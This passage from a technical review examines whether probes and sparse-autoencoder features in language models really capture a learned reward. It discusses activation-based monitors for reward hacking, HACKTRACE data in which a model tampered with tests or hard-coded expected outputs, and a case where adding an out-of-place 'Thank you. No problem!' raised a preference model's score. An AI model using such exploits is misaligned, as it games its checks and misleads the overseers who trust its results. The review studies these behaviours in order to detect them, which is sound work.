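averaged over all solutions. With all 16,384 features it was 0.005, meaning that the other group was on average barely farther away than a solution's own. They then kept only the features that individually separated the groups and mapped these to a low-dimensional space with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The score rose to 0.79, as if the other group were nearly five times as far away. The selection produced this jump, because they chose features for separating these solutions and then measured the separation on the same solutions.

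Nagilla and colleagues next tested how much of the difference was visible in the text. They trained a classifier on counts of words and short phrases, weighted towards the rarer ones (TF-IDF), without any activations. It reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. A second classifier reached 0.70 using only the solution's length, whether it closed its reasoning block, and whether it put a final answer in a box. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and this feature alone gave an AUC of 0.65. Length alone gave 0.60, with a median of 1,211 words for the high-reward solutions and 453 for the low-reward ones.

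Finally, they repeated the analysis with an SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text for the same model. The silhouette score was 0.012 with all features, and no single feature passed their selection threshold. Even with UMAP applied to the 50 features that differed most between the groups, the score was only 0.02. They conclude that the 0.79 came from fitting an SAE to this particular collection, and that the SAE had largely captured whether a solution was complete.

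The evidence for a confound is good, but the claim that it is "largely" completeness is harder to defend. The AUC of 0.70 for the three structural cues has a spread of ±0.20, so it could be close to chance. The word classifier still scored 0.83 after digits and answer formatting were removed from the text, so something in the wording other than completeness also distinguishes the groups, perhaps the subject of the problem.

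The result from the general-purpose SAE is also weaker than it looks, because a silhouette score can be near zero even when a linear probe would classify very well. Suppose activations have 1,000 coordinates, each with standard deviation 1 within each group, and the two groups' means differ by 4 in one coordinate. Random variation in the other coordinates dominates the distances between examples, so the silhouette score is about 0.004. A linear probe that uses the right coordinate still classifies 98% of examples correctly. The general-purpose SAE may therefore contain reward-relevant features that this analysis could not detect. Nagilla and colleagues also note that the study lacks a control SAE trained in the same way on unfiltered solutions, which would show whether selecting by reward made any difference.

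Completeness is a spurious correlate if the claim is that the features measure the quality of reasoning. But many mathematics rewards give some credit for the correct format, and Nagilla and colleagues do not list what theirs rewards. If it includes format, a probe that detects boxed answers is reading part of the actual reward. Nagilla and colleagues also do not describe training Llama on this reward. Without such training, even a perfect separation would show only how Llama encodes other models' solutions, and could not be evidence of a learned reward.

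A probe can also score well by reading a benchmark's phrasing. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes to classify moral scenarios. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes were 84% accurate on utilitarian judgements and 95% accurate on judgements about virtue. But when the scenarios were reworded without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with their predictions for the originals, so they had partly learned the benchmark's phrasing.

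### Labels that identify the model

Researchers who study reward hacking often compare a model that hacks with one that does not. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, made such a pair by fine-tuning two adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. They trained the control adapter on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way they are graded. They gave both adapters the same test prompts, passed the activations through SAEs, and trained linear classifiers to predict which adapter the activations came from. They use the average prediction over tokens and layers as the probability that an answer is a hack.

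The labels therefore record which adapter wrote an answer, not whether the answer is a hack. If the hack adapter answers a question honestly, the classifier still learns to call that answer a hack. Both adapters get identical prompts, so the classifier can't tell them apart by the questions. But each adapter writes its own answers, and because the two datasets cover different tasks in different styles, those answers may also differ in length, vocabulary and tone.

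The activations may differ even when the text is the same. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes 20 models, each fine-tuned on one of five hidden words, such as "moon" or "leaf". Linear probes could predict the hidden word from the activations when the researchers controlled the text, and when the text was unrelated to the word. Fine-tuning evidently leaves a trace that a probe can find even when the model shows no relevant behaviour. Wilhelm and colleagues' classifiers could be detecting a trace like this.

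Their best reply is that the monitor transfers to adapters it was not trained on. They fine-tuned more adapters on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking data. The monitor's average probability rose with the proportion for Falcon and Llama models, and less regularly for Qwen. This is weaker support than it seems, because a trace of the reward-hacking training data would presumably also grow with its proportion.

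Wilhelm and colleagues also compared the monitor's decisions with those of GPT-4o, which read the answers and judged whether each one was a hack. This is better evidence because GPT-4o had no access to the activations. For the mixed adapters, agreement was between 0.76 and 0.95, measured by F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases flagged). But each score covers one adapter. If 82% of an adapter's answers belong to one class, a monitor that assigns every answer to that class gets an F1 of 0.90 for that class without distinguishing any two answers. To rule this out, one would also need to know how often each adapter hacked.

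A more convincing test would compare honest and hacked answers from the same model. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, criticize Wilhelm and colleagues for not doing this and collect the data needed to do it. They had a single model, Qwen3-8B, make 173,561 attempts at programming problems under system prompts that permitted shortcuts. GPT-5.4 labeled most of the attempts individually, and a rule labeled the rest. An attempt counts as a shortcut if, for example, the model tampered with the tests or wrote the expected outputs into its code, even if the trick failed. Counting failed tricks matters because a probe trained only on successful hacks might learn to predict success.

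Jiang and colleagues compute the AUC separately for each programming problem and then average. Otherwise, a probe could score well by recognising problems that are easy to cheat on. Their best monitor reached 0.997, but it combines activations with features of the finished code and tests, so this score doesn't measure what the activations contribute. The text features are likely to be highly predictive, because where the policy could edit the tests, 98.2% of its shortcuts involved editing them, and a program can detect an edited test without using the network's activations.

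The same problem would arise if someone looked for a learned feedback pattern by training a probe to distinguish a policy from its starting model. Reward training may change the policy's vocabulary and answer length, and may also teach it something about reward. The probe could use any of these changes to tell the two models apart.

### Baselines

Each of these explanations predicts that some simpler or less relevant comparison will do about as well as the probe.

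| Possible reason for high accuracy | Comparison to run |
|---|---|
| The probe memorised the task | The same probe on random labels that keep any pattern it could exploit, such as position |
| The activations are rich enough to decode almost anything | The same probe on an untrained network, and on the policy's starting model |
| The labels follow wording, length or format | Classifiers that see only the text, or only its length and format |
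| The labels identify a model | Honest and hacked answers to the same prompt from one policy |

Text-only baselines take little compute, and recent papers have made them fairly standard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and a rule that always predicts the most common label, and it reports the probe's margin over the strongest baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses four baselines: character sequences, words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and the average of the input embeddings before the network processes them. The average embedding would be especially useful for a reward like VADER's. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a baseline that uses only the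 number of characters and requires no training. Probes for value need a similar baseline that uses the length of the question.

How much a probe adds to word counts varies a great deal. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts predicted toxicity with an AUC of about 0.90, which leaves an activation probe little room to improve. For sentiment, word counts reached 0.83 and the activation-based method reached 0.97, because counts miss negation and sarcasm. The toxicity baseline fell from 0.90 to 0.84 when trained on 500 labelled examples instead of about 5,000, so a researcher who trains the baseline on too few examples will overestimate what the activations add.

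Ordinary test sets may contain too few cases where the wording misleads. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a test of predicting which capability a request called for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified the property that the wording disguised 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on phrases and sentence embeddings.

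A probe that beats a text baseline may still not be reading the reward. The network computes its activations from the text, so the probe may be reading a subtler correlate of the reward, such as the difficulty of the problem, that word counts can't express. If the probe only ties the baseline, its accuracy is no evidence that the activations contain the reward, though they still might.

Researchers can also remove a known correlate from the data instead of measuring its effect. Nearly all of Nagilla and colleagues' high-reward solutions have a boxed answer, and so do about 690 of the low-reward ones. Comparing only solutions with boxed answers, matched by problem and approximate length, would show whether anything still separates high reward from low. Any second method used to identify the reward-relevant features should use the same matched solutions. Otherwise, both methods could agree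 because they picked out the features for boxed answers.

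## Finding reward-relevant features without the probe

Researchers have used four kinds of evidence to decide which features in an SAE's dictionary are relevant to the reward: what a feature seems to mean, whether it is more active on rewarded text, how much it adds to a reward model's score, and how the score changes when they remove it. Different kinds of evidence can select quite different features from the same dictionary. Some rely on the same labels used to train the probe, which makes agreement with the probe more likely.

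### Descriptions

The simplest rule is to have a language model describe each feature and judge whether the description fits the training task, as Marks and colleagues did with GPT-4. The judging model has no access to the probe or the reward labels.

The rule depends on the descriptions being accurate. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) had one language model describe each feature from five examples. A second model used the description to annotate 300 new examples, and they kept the feature if these annotations correlated significantly with its strength. This test is lenient because, with a correction for the 32 features tested per dataset, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant. A description can therefore pass while explaining only 3% of the variation in a feature's strength. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point for looking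 at the data.

The judge's ratings seem more reliable. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and human annotators to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant 500 random features of a reward model were to safety. The ratings were identical for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. But GPT-4o and the annotators saw the same example texts, and neither could see whether the reward model used the feature, so their agreement shows only that GPT-4o interprets the examples much as people do.

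A bigger problem is that the judge starts from what the training was supposed to reward. If a reward model has learned to penalise web addresses, a judge looking for features related to helpfulness is unlikely to pick out the one for "https". The judge can just as easily make the opposite mistake. In the film-review policy, it would accept a sentiment feature that existed before reward training, even if the policy no longer used it.

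### Differences between preferred and rejected answers

Another rule selects features that are more active on preferred answers than on rejected ones, or the reverse. Shi and colleagues applied it to reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 pairs of answers from two safety datasets. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through the network, and measured each feature at the last token of every sentence. If $h_i^+$ is the total strength of feature $i$ over all preferred answers and $h_i^-$ its total over all rejected ones, its score is

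$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it stops rare features from getting high scores by chance. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40, but one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 rated highest.

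The score also depends on length, because the totals are sums over sentences. Suppose a feature is equally active at the end of every sentence, and the preferred answers have twice as many sentences. Its totals might be 200 for the preferred answers and 100 for the others, which gives a score of 0.25 even though the feature does not distinguish good sentences from bad ones. The effect would be larger on the mathematics solutions that Nagilla and colleagues studied, because the length gap there was wider. GPT-4o's relevance rating should remove many such features, and dividing each total by the number of sentences would correct the scores of those that remain.

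GPT-4o described the highest-scoring feature, with a score of 0.59, as responding to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. But if 0.59 is the signed score, the feature was more active on the preferred answers, which are supposed to be the safer ones. The feature may also respond when an answer mentions harm in order to refuse a request, or the description may be wrong.

Shi and colleagues tested their 32 features by using them to find the training pairs with the clearest safety contrast. They swapped the labels on these pairs, which made up 5% of the data, and trained a new reward model. For the smaller of their two models, accuracy on a safety benchmark fell from 92% to 72%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90%. Swapping the same number of random labels left safety accuracy at 93%. The features are evidently good at finding pairs that teach a reward model about safety.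 But a text classifier trained to recognise unsafe answers might find the same pairs, and Shi and colleagues never removed a feature from a reward model to see whether its scores changed.

Movva and colleagues looked for differences in the text itself, without using the activations of any reward model or policy. They converted both answers in a pair into embeddings, vectors that summarise a text's meaning, and trained a small SAE on the difference between the two. They then estimated each feature's effect on people's choices while controlling for length:

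$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if people preferred the first answer, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ come from the fit. If $\beta_j$ is 0.4, a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature raises the first answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 60%.

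On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. Preferences also varied between datasets, with flippant jokes helping on Reddit but hurting in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants. Averaged over seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. A few dozen properties of the text therefore account for much but not all of what a reward model can predict.

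These features are candidates for what a network might have learned. To use them in the check, a researcher would still need to find the matching features inside the network, for instance by looking for SAE features active on the same texts. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so the method is of little use for mathematics and code. Since the regression includes only one feature at a time, it can also attribute the same preference to both of two features that usually occur together.

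Researchers can also find features that correlate with reward by comparing paired answers. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method that generates pairs of answers with different formatting or style, identifies the SAE features that respond to the change, and suppresses them when the reward model scores an answer. A reward probe that relies heavily on those features is probably reading style. For the main comparison, researchers need pairs that have the same format and length but earn different rewards.

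### Contributions to a reward model's score

A reward model's score is a linear function of its last activation, so an SAE can split the score into contributions from individual features. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, gives the formula

$$r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w_r \cdot d_i) + c$$

where $w_r$ holds the weights of the reward readout, $d_i$ is feature $i$'s direction in the dictionary, and $c$ is a constant. If $w_r \cdot d_i$ is 0.2 and the feature's strength is 3, the feature adds 0.6 to the score. The sum is only approximate because the SAE does not rebuild the activation perfectly. For an earlier layer it is a rougher guide, since the remaining layers still transform the activation before it reaches the readout.

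Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the split exact by designing a reward model around it. They call the design SARM. They trained an SAE on activations from the middle of a Llama model, discarded all the later layers, and computed the reward directly from the features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

They then trained the weights $w_i$ and the remaining Llama layers on preference pairs, leaving the SAE's encoder unchanged. Features for calculation and ethical considerations received positive weights, and features for insults and harmful advice received negative ones. When they changed the weight of a safety feature, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose and other scores barely moved. Changing a weight in this design can affect only texts on which the feature is active, which makes this result less informative.

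Their largest model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model that another group trained on a similar base. Replacing the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, which still beat several published reward models. So the pretrained features help, but a good benchmark score is weak evidence that they match their descriptions. One of the examples for the "ethical considerations" feature is a sentence inviting the user to ask more questions. Training may also have changed what the features respond to, since the layers below the encoder kept changing. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by generating the descriptions after training.

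SARM is a new network, so its weights do not show how an existing reward model computes its score. They also resemble a probe's weights, since both come from fitting a linear function to human preferences. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is even closer to a probe. It selects preference-related SAE directions in a language model and trains a small reward head on them. If that head is linear, it is a reward probe with a restricted set of inputs, and comparing another probe with it would mostly test whether two fits to the same kind of data give similar results.

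### Rebuilding the reward from behaviour

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the policy's answers and needs no access to the original reward model. In theory, if a policy has fully optimised its reward under the penalty for drifting from the starting model, that reward equals the implicit reward from DPO plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. *IR3* estimates this reward with a separate network. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the trained policy and four from the starting model. It learns to score the trained policy's answer highest, and so, in effect, learns what reward training made more common.

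They tested this on policies trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the rebuilt and original rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. With GPT-4 as the judge, new policies trained on the rebuilt reward won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies, where 50% would be an even split. The reconstruction is fairly good but not unique, because several rewards can produce the same policy, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. Real policies also don't fully optimise their reward, so the network may learn an accidental change in phrasing as part of the reward.

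They next trained an SAE on the rebuilt network's last activation and calculated each feature's contribution to the score. To find features associated with reward hacking, they compared a feature's average contribution on known hacked answers, $\bar H_i$, with its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on ordinary answers:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They flagged features with a positive $\bar H_i$ and an $H_i$ above 2. For a policy that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features and grouped them into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. The combined contribution of the flagged features distinguished hacked answers from others with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule designed for this kind of hacking.

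Rare features pass the threshold more easily than common ones. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the score whenever it is active. If it is active on 1% of ordinary answers and 25% of hacked ones, $H_i$ is 2.4 and the feature passes. If it is active on half of ordinary answers and all hacked ones, $H_i$ is only 1 and it fails. A common feature could explain much of the hacking without being flagged. The method also needs between 100 and 500 hacked examples, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like.

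### Ablation and attribution patching

The most direct way to find out whether a feature affects a reward model's score is to ablate it and compute the score again. With 32,000 features, however, this means running the model up to 32,000 times per text. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the score. The formula, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains, is a first-order Taylor approximation. Applied to an SAE feature, it is

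$$\Delta r_i \approx (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's current strength and $z_i'$ its replacement, which is zero for an ablation. If a feature has strength 2 and the slope is 0.5, the formula predicts that ablating it will lower the reward by 1. The algorithm that computes gradients during training supplies the slopes for all features in one backward pass.

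Attribution patching can be badly wrong if the slope changes between the feature's current strength and zero. Suppose the reward depends on a feature as $r = z - z^2/4$, and the feature's strength is 2. The slope there is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect, but ablation lowers the reward from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the slope at several points between the current strength and zero. The slopes at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 average 0.5, and multiplying by the change in strength, −2, gives the correct change in reward, −1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a version of this with ten steps. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that plain attribution patching is usually good for SAE features but sometimes underestimates their effects, and that integrated gradients improve the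 estimates considerably. It is also worth checking the most important estimates with real ablations, because a few components can cause most of the error. In a test on GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total.

In 2024, researchers used this combination on an open-source preference model (a reward model trained on human comparisons) with about seven billion parameters. They trained SAEs on six layers, with about 32,000 features each, and selected the 2,000 pairs of answers whose rewards differed most. They used attribution patching with four integration steps to choose the 300 features with the largest estimated effects. They then ablated these one at a time, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate all 32,000.

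Many of the features with large effects were superficial. One was active on "know" after "I don't", and ablating it raised the reward of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the reward for parts of web addresses or repeated text, while features for thanks and for conceding an error raised the reward. The researchers could exploit these features to get a high reward for a bad answer. Adding an out-of-place "Thank you. No problem!" to a statement that Paris is the capital of France increased its reward.

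The training data suggest where the penalty on web addresses came from. In the human preference dataset, "https://" appears only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. A preference model can therefore improve its predictions overall by penalising all web addresses, even though this makes many of them wrong. Ablation identified this feature, which a judge working from descriptions would probably have missed.

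Ablation often failed to close the reward gap. Removing four features related to thanks lowered the reward of the padded answers, but in most versions it stayed above that of the plain answer. Removing the five most important web-address features did not make up for the penalty either. Some of the remaining gap may come from information the SAE failed to capture, and some from changes the researchers made by accident, such as adding punctuation along with a phrase. Duplicate features are another likely cause. If the reward depends on the larger of two features and both have strength 1, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both lowers the reward by 1. Testing features one at a time would miss both. The researchers found that also removing a second feature for repeated text closed more of the gap than removing the first alone.

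Selecting the 2,000 most extreme pairs may also miss features that matter only for ordinary comparisons. The SAEs for later layers reconstructed activations less accurately, and their features were harder to interpret.

Ablation can contradict the other rules. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example of why. Two coordinates of an activation are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that coordinate has no effect. Ordinary data can't show which coordinate the output depends on, because the two never differ.

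Guo and colleagues tested four language models on tasks such as recalling capitals and doing arithmetic, with no reward involved. Gradient-based estimates correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the probability of the correct answer in 91% to 97% of cases, while linear probes did so in only 17% to 35%. The gap overstates how often the probes pointed the wrong way, because a prediction of no change counted as an error. The probes also read only the last token, so they missed features that were active only earlier. Reward probes can have the same problem. A feature that represents thanks may be active in the middle of an answer and affect the reward, but a comparison at the last token would miss it if it is no longer active there.

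Contributions to the score can also be misleading. Nadaf compared them with the effects of replacing activations in two reward models, using whole attention and MLP blocks instead of SAE features. The rank correlation averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. For one pair of answers about helpfulness, the last MLP block made the largest contribution, 5.60, but replacing its output had almost no effect, while replacing the first block's output changed the score by 30.31. Nadaf tested only one pair for each of three qualities per model, so the exact correlations mean little. The early blocks' large effects also don't show that those blocks are specific to reward. Replacing the first block's output probably damages the network's processing of every word, which would ruin its performance on almost any task.

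### How independent each method is

A second method is most useful when it does not repeat the probe's mistakes. If the two share labels, an annotator's liking for long answers affects both. If they share texts, both can pick up the same accidental patterns. They can also share a dictionary when the researcher expresses the probe in terms of SAE features, and then neither can detect a reward feature that the SAE lacks. If GPT-4o grades the training answers and also rates the features, its preferences influence both results.

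| Rule for choosing features | Labels | Texts | Dictionary | Judge | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the task | Not used | Shared if the probe's texts supply the examples | Shared | Shared if one model grades answers and rates features | Features that affect reward for no obvious reason |
| More active on preferred or rejected answers | Shared | Usually shared | Shared | Needed only to filter the list | Rare features; whether a feature affects the score |
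| Differences between text embeddings | Shared | Usually shared | Separate | Describes the features | Correctness; whether the network represents the property |
| Weights in a purpose-built reward model | Usually shared | Sometimes shared | Separate | Describes the features | How an existing network computes reward |
| Reward rebuilt from behaviour | Uses hacked examples | Mostly separate | Separate | Describes the features | Common features; whether the policy contains them |
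| Ablation changes the score | Uses the score itself | Can be separate | Shared | Not needed | Features with duplicates |

Where the table lists a shared dictionary, it assumes that the probe and the SAE read the same network. A researcher can avoid using the same texts for both methods by fitting the probe on half the data and choosing features on the other half. This removes agreement caused by accidents in particular texts, but not agreement caused by biases present in both halves, such as annotators favouring long answers. A second SAE would reduce the dependence on one dictionary, though SAEs trained on the same activations don't always learn the same features.

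Ablation is the closest to an independent test because it measures an effect the probe was never trained to predict. It is not fully independent, since the probe's target is often a reward model's score. Selecting features by their descriptions depends less on the labels, but someone who expects the reward to be about sentiment may choose a sentiment probe and then accept sentiment features as confirmation.

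### From reward models to policies

Most of these studies examine reward models, while the probes of interest usually read policies. A policy is a different network with its own SAE dictionary, so the cosine between a reward-model feature and a policy probe's weights is meaningful only if the two networks' coordinates still correspond. They may roughly correspond if both networks started as copies of the same language model, but a researcher has to check this.

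The two networks may also have learned different things. Even if a preference model rewards "Thank you. No problem!", training can't reinforce the phrase unless the policy produces it, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes such unusual answers even less likely. Features found in a reward model therefore show what would earn reward, and the policy may have learned to respond to only some of them. Beigi and colleagues' method gets closer to what the policy learned because it uses the policy's answers, but its features belong to a third network and may have no counterpart in the policy.

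The safest option is to choose the features inside the policy itself. Descriptions and activity differences work there without modification. Attribution patching needs a different quantity to differentiate, because the reward depends on words that the policy samples, and a gradient cannot pass through that random choice. One substitute is the difference in log-probability between a high-reward completion $y_c$ and a low-reward completion $y_r$ of the same prompt:

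$$m = \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

A researcher could rank features by their estimated effect on $m$, then ablate the highest-ranked ones and have the policy write new answers. If the answers remain fluent but earn less reward, the features contribute to the rewarded behaviour. Repeating this on the starting model would show whether the effect existed before reward training.

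Comparing a reward-model feature with a policy feature takes more evidence. Both should be active on the same texts, including texts that separate the property from its usual correlates, such as rude messages that contain the word "thanks". Ablating the reward-model feature should then reduce the reward for thanks, and ablating the policy feature should make the policy write thanks less often. If all of this holds, we can reasonably say that the two features concern the same property. The policy feature could still reflect a habit of thanking people rather than an estimate of the reward for doing so.

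## A full example: probes for learned feedback patterns

Marks and colleagues provide the clearest example of the whole check. They trained policies on known rewards, fitted probes to the policies, had GPT-4 pick out relevant features, and checked the probes against those features. They began the work in 2023 and presented it at NeurIPS in 2024. The policies that went through the full check have only 70 to 160 million parameters, so the study is more useful as a trial of the method than as evidence about current models.

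### Training the policies

In the first task, Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m (the numbers are parameter counts in millions) continued the openings of IMDb film reviews. Marks and colleagues trained them with PPO on the VADER reward, a fifth of the summed word ratings. They added the clip because training collapsed without it. The sum also includes words in the opening, which the policy did not write. Unless the reward is clipped, those words add an amount that depends only on the prompt, so training does not push the policy to learn anything about them.

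*Beyond Training Objectives* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also gives the mean rewards before training. Training raised the mean from 0.26 to 2.07 for Pythia-70m, from −0.27 to 1.95 for Pythia-160m, and from 0.68 to 1.43 for GPT-Neo. For a reward of 2.07, the ratings in a text must add up to about 10, which takes only three or four words like "great". A policy could reach this by overusing a few positive words without learning that VADER rates "great" at 3.1 and "award" at 2.5, in which case a probe would have no graded reward to find.

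The other two tasks used DPO and were closer to ordinary practice. One used answer pairs from HH-RLHF, where the preferred answer is the more helpful and harmless one, and the other used a dataset that prefers the more toxic answer. Marks and colleagues trained the same three models on each task, along with Gemma-2b-it, which has about two billion parameters.

### Choosing layers and features

They next measured the Euclidean distance each layer's parameters had moved during training and kept the five layers that had moved most. They expected these layers to contain most of what the policy had learned about the feedback. Pythia-70m has only six layers, so the rule excluded just one. The rule matters more for larger models, where it could mislead because a small change in parameters may affect the output more than a large one.

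For each of the five layers they trained two SAEs on the MLP's activations. The smaller SAE has as many features as the activation has coordinates (512 for Pythia-70m, 768 for the other two models trained on VADER), and the larger has twice as many. They then looked for directions that appear in both dictionaries. For an entry $d$ in one dictionary, the match with the other dictionary $D'$ is

$$m(d) = \max_{d' \in D'} \cos(d, d')$$

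A match of 1 means the other SAE has a feature with exactly the same direction. The features an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary, so a feature that appears at both sizes is more likely to come from the network than from an accident of the SAE's training. But both SAEs learned from the same activations, so matching cannot filter out features that reflect peculiarities of the texts.

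The probe reads only the smaller SAE, which is poorly suited to undoing superposition. If a layer of Pythia-70m stores 2,000 features in 512 dimensions, at least 1,488 of them have no dictionary entry of their own. The choice of layers also made the SAEs worse. In a short test on Pythia-160m, the reconstruction loss was 0.053 in the selected layers, which were mostly deeper, and 0.023 in the lowest layers.

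Marks and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs can learn combinations of features, or features that are not in the network, but argue that a probe trained on the raw activations would still support their main claims. That argument holds for the probe, but it doesn't cover the check, which needs individual features to compare.

### A target made from distances

An ordinary reward probe learns from pairs of activations and rewards. Marks and colleagues wanted to find out how the policy itself valued each word, so they built sets of three texts that differ in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", instead of using VADER's ratings as targets. The earlier version describes 6,602 such triples, each made by cutting off an IMDb review at its first positive word and using GPT-3.5-Turbo to supply the neutral and negative replacements.

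For each triple, they measured how far the positive and negative words moved the SAE's features from where the neutral word put them. With $z_\ell(x)$ for the feature strengths at layer $\ell$ and $x^+$, $x^0$ and $x^-$ for the three words in context, the targets are

$$y^+ = \sum_{\ell} \|z_\ell(x^+) - z_\ell(x^0)\|_2, \qquad y^- = -\sum_{\ell} \|z_\ell(x^-) - z_\ell(x^0)\|_2$$

They rescaled these signed distances to the range of the VADER ratings, −4 to 4, and trained a linear regression to predict the rescaled distances from the feature strengths. The predictions for individual words are supposed to be the policy's version of the VADER lexicon.

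The size of a target depends on every difference between two words, not only on sentiment. Suppose "great" differs from "okay" by 1 in a feature for positive words, while "marvelous" differs from "okay" by 1 in the same feature and by 2 in a feature for unusual words. Their distances from "okay" are 1 and about 2.2, so "marvelous" gets a target more than twice as large as "great" does, even though VADER rates "marvelous" slightly lower, at 2.9 against 3.1.

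Marks and colleagues expect such differences to cancel out over a large and varied dataset, leaving sentiment as the only pattern that fits. This is partly true in this example. If negative words have the same mixture of common and unusual examples, their targets are −1 and −2.2, and a linear regression gives the feature for unusual words no weight. It then predicts 1.6 for every positive word and −1.6 for every negative one. The probe therefore learns whether a word is positive or negative, but not which positive words are better than others, because the sizes of the targets contain no information about that. If positive and negative words also differ in another way, such as how common they are, that difference does not cancel out.

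The sign does not come from the policy either. A distance is never negative, and Marks and colleagues added the minus sign because the lexicon classes the word as negative. If training had led a policy to treat "great" as an insult, the target would still be positive. The earlier version describes this problem as "possible contamination from the RLHF reward model". To address it, Marks and colleagues chose words that the policy very probably represents as clearly good or clearly bad. They note that this skews the probe's training towards extreme cases and leaves its accuracy on milder words uncertain.

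The reward therefore affects the target only through the choice of words and their signs, while the distances come from the network that produces the activations. The starting model would also provide such distances, since any competent language model distinguishes "great" from "okay". A probe trained the same way on the starting model might do about as well, but Marks and colleagues do not report such a probe.

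### Predicting the lexicon

To compare the probe's predictions with VADER, they used Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of words. A pair is concordant if the probe and VADER put the two words in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, and ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and random ordering gives about 0. They also counted how often the predicted sign was right.

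| | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | GPT-Neo-125m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.042 | 0.093 | 0.023 |
| p-value | 0.26 | 0.014 | 0.48 |
| Positive words with the right sign | 81% | 82% | 76% |
| Negative words with the right sign | 92% | 91% | 84% |
| Tau that these signs would imply | about 0.37 | about 0.37 | about 0.30 |

The correlation for Pythia-160m is statistically significant but small, though Marks and colleagues call it strongly significant and later high. It is significant at the usual 5% level, but only just if we allow for testing three models. A tau of 0.093 means that the probe orders about 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For the other two models, the data are compatible with no relationship.

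The last row of the table is calculated from the sign rates and is hard to reconcile with the first. When a pair has one positive and one negative word, the probe orders it correctly if it gets both signs right and incorrectly if it gets both wrong. If it gets only one right, the order could go either way. Across these mixed pairs, the fraction ordered correctly minus the fraction ordered incorrectly is about $p + q - 1$, where $p$ and $q$ are the fractions of positive and negative words with the right sign. For Pythia-160m, this is 0.73. In a list with equal numbers of positive and negative words, about half of all pairs are mixed, so tau should be about 0.37, four times the reported value, even if the probe orders the remaining pairs at random.

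The gap could arise if most of the words on the list shared a sign, since few pairs would then have opposite signs. Marks and colleagues describe their training data as highly imbalanced, but about 93% of the test words would have to share a sign to bring tau down to 0.093. The two results may also come from different word lists, or one of them may be wrong.

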